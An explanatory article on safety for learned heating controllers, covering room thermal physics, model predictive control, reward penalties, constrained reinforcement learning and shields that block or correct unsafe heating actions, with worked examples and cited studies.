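# Shields on learned heating controllers, and what they show about safety layers for other AI systems

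## What does a learned heating controller do, and which limits must it respect?

A heating controller sets how much heat a building gets, and when. In most buildings, an engineer wrote the rule it follows, which switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. A learned controller gets its rule from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Learned controllers are attractive because they could save energy. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (Lee, Pergantis and Kircher, 2026) cites an estimate that heating, ventilation and air conditioning cause 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and use about $1 trillion worth of energy a year.

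A program scored on energy use can save energy by letting rooms get cold or by overworking the machinery. To prevent this, engineers either train the controller under constraints or place a shield between it and the heating plant. The shield checks each action before the plant carries it out and replaces any that it predicts will break a limit. The shield itself is not learned. With either approach, the engineer must account for the physics of a heated room, which can be written in one line.

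### The room as a store of heat

A warm room in winter loses heat through its walls, windows and draughts, at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. It also stores heat, a little in the air and much more in plaster, brick and floors. An example room puts the two together:

T′ = T + (Δt / C) × [Q − U × (T − T_out)]

Here T is the room temperature now, T′ the temperature one time step later, T_out the outside temperature and Q the heating power. The time step Δt is one hour. The heat loss U is 0.2 kW for each kelvin (K, the same size as a degree Celsius) of difference between inside and outside. The heat capacity C is 5 kWh per kelvin, so warming the room by one degree takes 5 kWh. The heater gives at most 6 kW, and the occupants want at least 20 °C.

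Suppose it is 0 °C outside. At 20 °C the room loses 4 kW, so 4 kW of heating holds it steady. With the heater off it cools by 0.8 K in the first hour, while full power warms it by only 0.4 K. The room therefore takes less than three hours to cool from 20 °C to 18 °C and almost five to warm back up. Engineers call this slow response thermal inertia and measure it by the time constant C/U, which is 25 hours here. If the room is at 18 °C at seven in the morning, no controller can bring it to 20 °C until nearly noon.

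The example room's values are closer to those of a small house than a single room. Halloran, Lizana and McCulloch (2024), in *Quantifying national space heating flexibility potential at high spatial resolution*, estimated average values for homes in thousands of small areas of Britain. The medians were 6.5 kWh/K for heat capacity, 0.21 kW/K for heat loss and 30.6 hours for the time constant. With the heating off and 5 °C outside, a home with these median values takes 6.4 hours to cool from 21 °C to 18 °C, compared with 5.2 hours for the example room.

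The equation leaves out two things. The first is heat from sources other than the heating system. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) adds terms to the same balance for sunshine and for heat from people and appliances. Control engineers call these disturbances, along with the weather and opened windows, because they change the temperature and the controller cannot control them.

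The example room also leaves out delay, which if anything makes it easier to control than a real one. The parts of a real building store heat and warm at different speeds. The model house in *Design of experiments for Quick U-building method for building energy performance measurement* (2019) has many short time constants and a few much longer ones. Radiators full of hot water keep warming a room after the boiler stops. The delay is longer with underfloor heating because the heat has to get through the floor first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) name overheating and late response as the usual faults of underfloor heating.

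### Thermostats, planners and learners

The simplest controller is a thermostat, which switches the heat on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. If the example room's thermostat switches on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C, the heater starts about six times on a freezing day; with a gap of a quarter of a degree, it starts about twenty-four times. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a narrower gap keeps the temperature steadier but causes more switching and wear. Rule-based control adds schedules (cooler at night, warmer from seven) and often replaces the switch with a valve or compressor that opens further the colder the room is. These rules mostly take no account of future conditions. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, ran a conventional controller without forecasts in a simulated house whose permitted temperature range narrowed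 when the family came home. About half of its comfort violation fell in the two hours after a change of range.

Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead using a weather forecast and a model of the building, similar to the equation above but with more terms. At each step it searches for the sequence of heating powers that will cost least over the coming hours while keeping the temperature in range. It applies the first power in the sequence, measures the room again and makes a new plan. If the room is at 18 °C at 2 a.m. and must be at least 20 °C from 7 a.m., it starts heating at 2 a.m. The MPC controller in Liebeskind and colleagues' simulation planned 24 hours ahead in quarter-hour steps and tracked five temperatures, including those of the walls and the floor. However, someone has to build and calibrate the model for each building, and errors in the model or the forecast make the plan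 worse.

Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation to before the controller is installed. The *state* is what the learner observes, which in the same study was 27 numbers, including the distance to each temperature limit, the time of day and the weather forecast for the next twelve hours. The *action* is what it may set, in this case how hard a heat pump's compressor runs for the next fifteen minutes. The *reward* is a score for each step, lowered by the energy used and by a weighted penalty for being outside the temperature range. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total of rewards. Training took 1.2 million steps, or about 34 years of simulated heating, which is why hardly anyone trains from scratch in an occupied house. Manjavacas and colleagues trained their policy in a simulation of one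 particular home and then installed it there without further training. A trained policy computes each action in microseconds, while the planner needed about four seconds. This difference hardly matters for a decision due every fifteen minutes, though it can affect the cost of the computer.

A controller can be both a planner and a learner. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learner that contained a small planner. Training adjusted the planner's building model and cost function.

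### Why saving energy means a colder room

Heat loss grows with indoor temperature, so the energy term always favours a cooler room. In the example room, each degree less saves 0.2 kW, or 4.8 kWh a day, about 5% of the heating on a freezing day. If the occupants accept anything from 20 °C to 24 °C (their comfort band), exactly 20 °C uses the least energy, and any competent optimiser will settle there, whether it plans or learns. The controller is working correctly when it does this, but it gives up the 5 kWh of stored heat that a room at 21 °C could lose to a bad forecast or an open door before leaving the band. If the outdoor temperature is 5 °C lower than forecast for an hour, the room ends up 0.2 K colder than planned, so a room held at 20 °C falls 0.2 K below the band.

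Mulayim and colleagues tested a planner and a learner for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana whose owners wanted 19.5 °C on average. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under ordinary control, 19.1 °C under the planner and 18.3 °C under the learner. The learner cut energy use by 20.9% and the planner by 18.1%. After adjusting for the lower indoor temperatures, the savings were 8.0% for the learner and 11.3% for the planner. The tests took place in different winters and the error margins are wide, so the results are weak evidence about which method saves more, but a good part of the saving does seem to have come from lower temperatures.

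To say how bad a cold spell was, engineers use the Kelvin-hour (K h), the number of degrees outside the comfort band multiplied by the hours spent there. Against a limit of 20 °C, two hours at 19 °C make 2 K h, and so does one hour at 18 °C. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, calculate it for each time step as

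max(0, T_low − T, T − T_high) × Δt

where T_low and T_high are the edges of the band. They choose it over the share of time in violation because that share counts a shallow dip and a deep one alike. It is also the standard discomfort score in BOPTEST, a widely used simulator for comparing building controllers, where IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* averages it over the heated zones. One weakness is that it is a running total, hard to compare between buildings, as *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) points out. Ten Kelvin-hours over a winter is nothing much; in one night it is a cold house.

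We can use this unit to work out when a learner will go past the edge of the band and keep going. Keeping the example room one degree cooler for an hour saves 0.2 kWh and adds 1 K h of violation. If the reward's penalty for each kelvin-hour is equivalent to less than 0.2 kWh, the best policy is to leave the heating off. In simulations by Liebeskind and colleagues, this policy was optimal at the lowest penalties they tried, and the violation came to 2,390 K h in two weeks, an average of seven degrees outside the band.

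### Comfort limits and equipment limits

Missing a comfort limit by a little does little harm, and a few hours of heating undo it. The limit also depends on who is at home. In the BOPTEST house described in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), the band is 21–24 °C when people are in and 15–30 °C when they are out, so 18 °C is a violation only when someone is home. *Level(s) indicator 4.2* (Dodd, Donatello and Cordella, 2020), a user manual from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, also treats comfort as a matter of degree, using the time a building spends outside its comfort range as the indicator.

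Sometimes a brief violation is worth accepting to save energy. Shi and Jones let the user set a budget of Kelvin-hours outside the temperature band, and their planner relaxes the band while some of the budget remains. In one simulated house, with a budget equal to an average of 0.02 K outside the band, the planner used 31.9% less energy than the built-in controller, with less discomfort. Other violations are unavoidable. At −10 °C outside, the example room needs all 6 kW to stay at 20 °C, so on a colder night it will fall below the limit under any controller. Many real houses have more spare capacity. Lee and colleagues found that the heating in 74 American homes was on average 2.75 times as large as they estimated the design conditions required. Deep or prolonged cold can harm an infant or damage the pipes, but within a few degrees of the band, it is reasonable to accept a brief violation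 to save energy.

Equipment limits protect the plant, and staying below most of them at one time does not allow the controller to exceed them later. A circuit breaker trips at its rating even if demand was low for the previous hour. Water that is too hot can damage a floor. Manjavacas and colleagues kept the supply water for their learned controller between 25 °C and 45 °C.

Compressor cycling is a less clear-cut case, because each start strains a heat pump's compressor a little and the harm builds up gradually, as discomfort does. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) charges the learner 1.33 cents per start, which is the price of a €2,000 compressor divided by its rated life of about 150,000 starts. Two standard learning algorithms were trained on the same reward, which included this charge. One never switched the compressor off. The other switched it on 4.3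 times a day in the coldest test period, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary controller, and had a lower bill because it heated less.

At 4.3 starts a day, the compressor would take more than ninety years to use up its rated number of starts, so that rate is not alarming. But the learned controllers could act every fifteen minutes, and one that switched the compressor on and off at alternate steps would start it 48 times a day and reach the rated number in under nine years. Ahmed and colleagues note that most studies of learned heating control neither measure cycling nor penalise it. The result for the algorithm with no restarts is also somewhat doubtful, because it sometimes ran the compressor at a thousandth of its capacity, and according to the paper a real machine needs roughly 10% to 20% to run stably.

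Engineers usually set firm rules to limit this gradual wear. The heat-pump schedule in *Imitation learning with artificial neural networks for demand response* (2024) caps the number of starts and sets a minimum running level. In *Holding the Cold* (2026), on industrial refrigeration, a compressor that has started must stay on for a set number of minutes. Such a rule affects temperature, because the compressor then typically removes more heat than the rooms need. A heat pump under the same rule will overshoot its target temperature on a mild day. Equipment limits can therefore conflict with comfort limits, and somebody has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

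### Where a limit can be imposed

An engineer who wants to keep the example room at 20 °C or above and its heater at 6 kW or below can include those limits in the reward or the training procedure, apply them to the controller's actions, or build them into the equipment.

A limit included in the reward acts as a penalty, such as the 1.33 cents per start, and the learner will break the limit whenever doing so increases its total reward. A constraint in training is stricter. The engineer sets the total violation allowed, and the training procedure raises the penalty (then called a Lagrange multiplier) for as long as the learner exceeds that total. As Liebeskind and colleagues point out, this bounds the expected total over the training conditions, not the violation in any particular hour. Both methods shape the policy during training, but neither blocks a bad action once the controller is running.

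A shield enforces a limit by restricting the controller's actions. This is simple for maximum power. If the limit is 6 kW and the controller selects 7, the shield reduces it to 6. A temperature limit is harder to enforce because actions take time to affect the temperature, so the shield has to predict their effect. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a ventilation controller whose reward depends only on temperature, while separate logic overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide in the room above 1,000 parts per million.

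Finally, the manufacturer builds some protection into the equipment. Ahmed and colleagues note that field controllers normally have timers to prevent rapid cycling. In the Indiana house, the learner did not control the compressor directly. It sent a target temperature to the thermostat, in half-degree steps, and the heat pump's own controls ran the compressor. As a result, the heat pump's power draw sometimes differed considerably from what the learner had planned, and Mulayim and colleagues suspect that this mismatch impaired some of its later learning. The built-in controls also enforce only the limits that the manufacturer chose. They protect the compressor from almost any instruction, but they don't prevent a bedroom from being kept at 16 °C.

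## Can the limits be taught during training?

If training could teach a controller to respect every limit, the building would not need a shield. The simplest method is the weighted penalty in the reward:

r = −(energy used) − w × (violation)

When the violation is in kelvin-hours, the penalty weight w for the example room is in kWh per kelvin-hour. Researchers mostly choose w by trying values until the results look reasonable. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures whose weights researchers had set by trial and error.

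### How large the weight must be

In the example room, a penalty weight below 0.2 kWh per kelvin-hour makes it best to leave the heating off. Any weight above 0.2 makes it best to hold the room at 20 °C, so 0.3 and 300 lead to the same steady temperature. The 0.2 kWh is the limit's shadow price, the extra energy needed per kelvin-hour to meet a slightly stricter limit. A penalty with a weight above the shadow price has the same solution as a firm limit, provided that some controller can meet the limit. Control engineers call this an exact penalty, and the usual reference for its use in MPC is Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

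The result depends on the penalty growing in proportion to the violation. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation instead, a room x degrees too cold for an hour incurs a penalty of w × x² and saves 0.2 × x, so the best x is 0.1/w. With a weight of 1, the room stays 0.1 K below the limit, and no finite weight eliminates the violation completely.

Even in one room, the shadow price changes with the time of day. Warming the room from 18 °C at 2 a.m. to 20 °C at 7 a.m., with 0 °C outside, takes five hours of heating, the last four at full power. So to make the room 0.1 K warmer at 7 a.m., the heater must give more heat in the first hour, and the room then loses a little more heat in every hour that follows. This uses about 0.11 kWh more energy and avoids 0.1 K h of violation (if the room would otherwise have caught up by 8 a.m.), so the shadow price is about 1.1 kWh per kelvin-hour.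 When it is −5 °C outside, the warm-up takes nine hours and the shadow price is about 2.1 kWh per kelvin-hour. A learner trained with a weight of 0.3 would hold 20 °C all afternoon but still start heating too late on cold mornings.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured the shadow price of comfort in simulated commercial buildings by running the same planner with different penalty weights and comparing the comfort lost with the energy and carbon saved. Their benchmark gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each. One unit of lost comfort saved about 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon, so the benchmark's comfort weight was about four times the shadow price. With a large enough penalty weight, the planner scored within 0.2% of a version with firm limits. At three-tenths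 of that weight, it lost six times as much comfort as the firm version, for 3% less energy and carbon. At a tenth, it practically stopped maintaining comfort. The shadow price also varies between buildings, and a weight tuned on one set was too low for some others.

A large enough weight ensures only that the *best* policy respects the limit, and training still has to find that policy. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on the benchmark's own score, and after three million steps it had still not learned to keep rooms reliably within the band. They suspect the signal was too faint, because all the rooms in a building shared a single reward and one cold room barely changed it.

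### Letting the training procedure set the weight

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the choice of a weight with the choice of a permitted amount of violation. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost c, which here is the violation at each step. The task is to

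maximise J_r = E[Σ γᵏ r_k] subject to J_c = E[Σ γᵏ c_k] ≤ d

The reward r_k at time step k now contains only energy, and d is the bound that the engineer sets. E is the average over the weather, the occupants' behaviour and any randomness in the policy. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Liebeskind and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 with quarter-hour steps, so a violation a day ahead counts for 38% of one now.

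To solve this, the training procedure combines the two scores into one, the Lagrangian:

L = J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

For any fixed value of the Lagrange multiplier λ, this is the ordinary penalised problem with a weight of λ. The procedure alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ:

λ ← clip(λ + η × (J_c − d), 0, λ_max)

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes, and the clip keeps λ between zero and a cap. If the estimated violation exceeds the bound by 5 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.05. If the violation is below the bound, λ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. If the process settles with the limit just met, that price is the shadow price. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eitan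 Altman established in 1999 that, under mild conditions, solving the problem through multipliers gives the constrained optimum.

In practice the multiplier often fails to settle. The policy takes time to respond to a new λ, and λ keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the violations stop, the penalty is too high and the policy wastes energy. The multiplier then falls until the violations return. Underfloor heating overshoots for much the same reason. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised challenge. One remedy from control engineering is to make the update also react to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as an industrial PID controller does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this idea by also estimating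 the disturbances, and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation.

Constrained policy optimisation avoids the slow multiplier. It makes only small changes to the policy, and only those that it estimates will keep the violation within the bound. Kushwaha and colleagues give the guarantee that holds after each update:

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

δ limits the size of the update, and ε is the largest change in expected violation, across all states, from taking one action from the new policy. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. The overshoot is usually far smaller than the formula's worst case, but the guarantee is loose.

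### Why the bound covers an average and not each hour

The training procedure measures violations only by J_c, which is an average of totals. Suppose the bound amounts to 1 K h a night. A month with 29 nights without violations and one night of 30 K h satisfies it, although 30 K h means twelve hours at 17.5 °C. A policy that chooses each evening, with equal probability, between no violation and 2 K h also satisfies it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy for such a problem may have to randomise.

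The optimiser can also save energy by concentrating the violations. If their total is fixed, it saves the most by placing them where the shadow price is highest. In the example room, that is at seven o'clock on the coldest mornings, though the occupants would probably choose differently.

The average also covers only the training conditions. Chen and colleagues trained a Lagrangian learner for 1.2 million steps and then continued to 3 million. During the continuation, the comfort loss kept falling in training but rose from about 0.0006 to 0.0016 per step on building and climate combinations held back for testing. The learner still met the limit better on those combinations than it had early in training, but its training results were no longer a guide to how it would do elsewhere.

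Setting d to zero appears to solve the problem. Violations cannot be negative, so an average of zero would mean no violations in any hour the training covers.

### Zero tolerance in a simulated house

Liebeskind and colleagues tried this in a BOPTEST simulation of a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They compared MPC with two standard learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They tested two versions of each controller, one with a fixed penalty at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and one meant to enforce the comfort band strictly. The strict version used an exact penalty with a weight of 1,000 for MPC, and a Lagrange multiplier with d at zero and a cap of 100 for the learners. They trained every learner five times from different random starting points (seeds) and also tried fixed weights of 100.

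A weight of 1 makes one kelvin-hour count as much as 4 kWh of electricity for the whole house, so the twelve weights run from 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour. Energy use changed with the weight mainly between about 0.2 and 1.6 kWh. The results below are averages over three two-week test periods outside the summer.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.06 |
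| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 |
| MPC, strict | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.65 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 |

All the strict controllers broke the limit. No controller could have avoided this entirely, because the house has no cooling and a test period could begin with the temperature outside the band. Strict MPC used 8% less energy than the conventional controller and had less than a tenth of the violation. The Lagrangian learners also reduced the violation, but used 11% to 13% more energy than the conventional controller. Their violations varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of nearly half the mean.

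The unavoidable violations also explain why the multiplier λ ended at its cap of 100 in all ten runs. With d at zero, each update adds η × J_c to λ. J_c is never negative, so λ cannot fall, and it kept rising because some violation always remained. At the cap, one kelvin-hour counts as much as 400 kWh, slightly less than the 440 kWh or so that strict MPC used to heat the house for two weeks. Training was supposed to find the right weight for comfort, but in effect the researchers set it when they chose the cap.

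The Lagrangian learners did worse on comfort than the same algorithms with a fixed weight of 100. The tuning may explain part of the difference. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned the Lagrangian learners for low energy use, provided violation was no worse than the conventional controller's, but tuned the fixed-weight learners on a combination of energy use and violation, with violation weighted heavily.

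The last kelvin-hours take the most energy to avoid. At weights in the sensitive range, the house uses between about 0.1 and 0.6 kWh more for each kelvin-hour avoided. Going from a weight of 2 to the strict version takes 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG, which is more than most households would accept to remove a slight chill.

Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms used within about 2% of the same energy, while switching to the strict version raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by 30% to 33% for the learners. Since the multipliers were all at their cap, this mostly compares a weight of 2 with a weight of 100, and a different cap would have given different percentages. The algorithms differed more on comfort than on energy.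 At a weight of 2, MPC had half the comfort violation of either learner, but it also had better information, including forecasts of the heat from people and appliances and a model fitted to the simulation it controlled. The results come from one building in one climate with perfect forecasts, and forecast errors could affect the strict and weighted versions differently.

### Allowing a small violation

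If a bound of zero is unworkable, a small positive one may work better. Sanchez and Cai (2025), in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, tested this on cooling in a simulated office modelled on one in Indiana. Electricity cost almost three times as much from noon to six as at other times, so a good controller cools the building in the morning and lets it warm up in the afternoon. They measured savings against a controller that minimised energy use at each step. MPC with a perfect model saved 22.5% of the electricity cost while keeping the temperature within the comfort band.

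With fixed penalties, the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. One standard algorithm saved 25.9% at a weight of 0.1, with about 30 K h of violation in a month. At a weight of 1 it saved 9.0% with 1.4 K h of violation, and at 10 it saved 8.4% with 0.1 K h. Constrained policy optimisation, also with a neural network, saved 12.3% with about 1 K h. When Sanchez and Cai replaced the network with a linear policy, which bases its choice on weighted sums of the observations, the saving rose to 16.1% and the violation fell to 0.3 K h.

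Between the two neural networks, the constraint gained about three percentage points over a reasonable fixed weight, and the engineers did not have to search for that weight. The linear policy brought a larger gain, but Sanchez and Cai did not test it with a fixed penalty, so it is hard to say how much of that gain came from the constraint. Training became unstable when they set the bound to zero, while small positive values worked well. They also found that the learner needed more than ten months of data, which is a long time for an office to tolerate a controller that is still making mistakes.

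Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024) also needed data, so they built a new simulator of buildings, I4B, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*. They too treat heating as a constrained problem, in which the controller saves energy while keeping the residents comfortable. Liebeskind and colleagues describe their learner as a constrained version of SAC with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises more steeply as the violation approaches its bound.

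Whatever the method, the engineer has to choose the bound, and a small average deviation can add up to a good deal of discomfort. An average of 0.05 K, for example, comes to about 17 K h over two weeks, which is more than either Lagrangian learner accumulated in the Brussels house.

### What a trained limit guarantees

At best, training produces a policy that keeps the average violation within a chosen bound under conditions like those it trained on. This may be enough for comfort limits, and an engineer can test the policy on a few simulated winters and look at the worst nights as well as the average.

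Most of these guarantees apply only once training has finished. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that keeping the intermediate policies safe is much harder and usually requires extra assumptions, such as having a safe policy to start from. Training in a simulator avoids exposing occupants to unsafe intermediate policies, but the average then covers only simulated houses and weather.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that sets one for each state, so violations can be penalized more heavily on a cold morning than on a mild afternoon. This addresses the concentration of violations in the costliest hours, but it makes the oscillation worse unless the training procedure corrects for it. The finished controller also still runs without a check on its actions.

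Keeping to an equipment limit most of the time is not enough. If a circuit breaker trips at 6 kW, a learned controller that makes a decision every quarter-hour and stays below 6 kW in 9,999 steps out of 10,000 will trip it about once every three and a half months of heating. More training or a higher penalty may make this rarer, but nothing in a neural network trained this way rules out an output of 7 kW in a situation that was not in its training. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that engineers who need a limit to hold at every step often enforce it from outside the policy, with a safety layer or a shield.

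## How does a shield decide which actions to allow?

A shield predicts what a proposed action would lead to and compares the prediction with a written limit, the specification. It makes the prediction from a constraint model, which consists of equations, their parameters and current measurements. For the example room, the heat balance given earlier can serve as the constraint model. Suppose the room is at 20.3 °C, the outdoor temperature is −5 °C and the learned controller proposes 2 kW for the next hour. The room loses 5.06 kW, so

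T′ = 20.3 + (1/5) × (2 − 5.06) = 19.69 °C

The limit is 20 °C, so the shield rejects the proposal of 2 kW. Setting T′ to 20 and solving for the power gives 3.56 kW. A shield that looks one step ahead therefore raises any proposal below 3.56 kW to that value and allows higher proposals, up to the heater's maximum of 6 kW. The calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller arrived at 2 kW, so the same shield would work for a different neural network or for a person turning a dial.

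Shields differ mainly in how far ahead they look, and in whether they do most of the computing before installation or at every step.

### Masking and projection

If the heater has seven settings, from 0 to 6 kW in whole kilowatts, the shield can remove the unsafe ones, which here are 0, 1, 2 and 3 kW. Engineers call this masking. The software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the learned controller picks one. *Towards Safe Model-Free Building Energy Management using Masked Reinforcement Learning* applies masking to heating, cooling and battery storage, and reports costs 6% below those of a rule-based controller. Its learned controller needs no equations for the building, but a mask always requires some knowledge of when an action is unsafe. One measurement is enough to apply a rule such as "do not charge a full battery", but enforcing a temperature limit requires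 predicting how each action will affect the temperature.

Masks suit short lists. A house with eleven floor-heating circuits, each with a valve that is open or shut, already has 2,048 settings to check at every step. For a continuous action such as heating power, there is no list at all, and the usual method is projection. The shield replaces the proposed action ã by the nearest action a that the constraint model predicts to be allowed:

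min ‖a − ã‖² subject to the predicted limits

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) used this projection to stop a robot arm from hitting obstacles while it learned to reach for targets. The projection was written as a quadratic program, which here means minimising a squared distance subject to limits that are linear in the action. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The heat balance is linear in the heating power, so a temperature limit fits this form. With one heater, the projection gives the 3.56 kW calculated above.

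When a controller sets several actions at once, the shield's correction depends on how it measures "nearest". Suppose two rooms share a 6 kW supply and the learned controller proposes 4 kW for each. The nearest allowed pair is 3 kW and 3 kW, even if one room is cold and the other is warm, because the projection measures distance in kilowatts, not comfort, and applies only the limits the engineer has written down. If those limits also require at least 3.56 kW for the first room to keep it in its band, the nearest allowed pair becomes 3.56 kW and 2.44 kW.

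Some equipment limits don't fit a quadratic program. For example, some heat pumps must be either off or running above roughly 10% to 20% of capacity. The allowed settings are then in two separate parts, so the solver has to compare the best point in each. Minimum running times cause the same difficulty, and they also require the shield to track when the compressor last started.

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, projected the cooling power of simulated houses in summer onto a set of allowed values. Unusually, their constraint model allowed only powers at which the indoor temperature would settle inside the comfort band if the power and the weather stayed constant.

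In the example room at −5 °C outside, with a band of 20–24 °C, the same rule allows only 5.0 to 5.8 kW. It would raise the proposed 2 kW to 5 kW, well above the 3.56 kW of the one-step shield. This keeps a room that starts inside the band there for as long as the weather holds. But if the room starts at 18 °C, a proposal of 5 kW passes the check, and the room is still only at 19.3 °C after 25 hours. The rule also forbids full power, which would warm the room faster. In a real building, cold walls can temporarily pull the air below the band even when the settled temperature lies inside it. Huo and colleagues used the same thermal parameters in the shield and in the simulator, so they did not test how the shield performs when its model is wrong.

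A one-step mask or projection guarantees that the *next* state is within the limits if the constraint model is right and at least one allowed action exists.

### Why one step is often too short

Suppose the temperature outside falls to −15 °C in the following hour. The one-step shield has let the room cool to exactly 20 °C, and the room now loses heat at 7 kW. The heater supplies at most 6 kW, so even at full power the room cools to 19.8 °C by the end of the hour. The shield applied its rule correctly but still let the room reach a state from which no action could keep the temperature in the band.

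The remedy is to calculate backwards. The room must be at 20 °C or more at the end of the cold hour, and during that hour it can have 6 kW at most. Solving the heat balance for the starting temperature gives 20.21 °C. To be at 20.21 °C an hour from now, the room needs 4.60 kW, so a two-step shield raises the proposed 2 kW to 4.60 kW. This takes about 1 kWh more than the one-step answer and avoids a dip of 0.2 K. A longer cold spell requires still more heat now:

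| Hours at −15 °C after the present one | Temperature needed at the end of this hour | Power needed now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 °C | 3.56 kW |
| 1 | 20.21 °C | 4.60 kW |
| 2 | 20.43 °C | 5.69 kW |
| 3 | 20.65 °C | 6.82 kW (more than the heater can give) |

Checking more often does not help, because with shorter steps the shield looks less far ahead unless it considers more of them. With quarter-hour steps, the example room at 20.3 °C cools only to 20.05 °C in one step with the heater off, so a one-step shield would allow the heater to stay off. The delay in underfloor heating makes this short look-ahead a bigger problem.

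### Working out the safe states beforehand

Designers can also do the backward calculation once, before installation, for every state the plant might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took this approach and gave the method its name in reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

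They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the rule for a closing valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve closes at one step, it must stay closed for the next two. The method covers only what logicians call safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite time. It covers "The room is never below 20 °C" but not "The room eventually gets warm", because no finite stretch of cold disproves the second rule. An engineer would have to add a deadline to that rule, such as seven o'clock.

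The shield also needs an abstract model of the tank, which here contains the water level, the valve setting and the ranges of inflow and outflow, but not energy, which is left to the learner. A program combines the rules and the model into a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and an opponent, which picks any inflow and outflow within the ranges. The program starts with all the states that obey the rules. It then deletes every state from which the opponent can force the tank out of the remaining set at the next step, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining states are safe, and the shield allows an action if it leads to a safe state whatever the opponent picks.

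For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in under a second. The shield enforces two limits that nobody wrote into the specification. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the three-second rule would keep the valve open long enough to fill the tank from 94 litres to 100, at 2 litres per second with no outflow. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and up to 3 litres can drain away in that time.

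Alshiekh and colleagues prove that with such a shield, the plant never breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour permitted by the model could then lead to a violation.

Both results depend on the model including everything the real plant can do. If the plant does something outside the model, that counts as a win for the controller in the game, because the shield only has to work where the model holds. Suppose the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second. The shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank would overflow.

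The model can be coarse as long as it allows for everything that could happen. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. The shield's only information was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by up to 7.5 degrees, which gives a turning circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels is enough warning. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of training.

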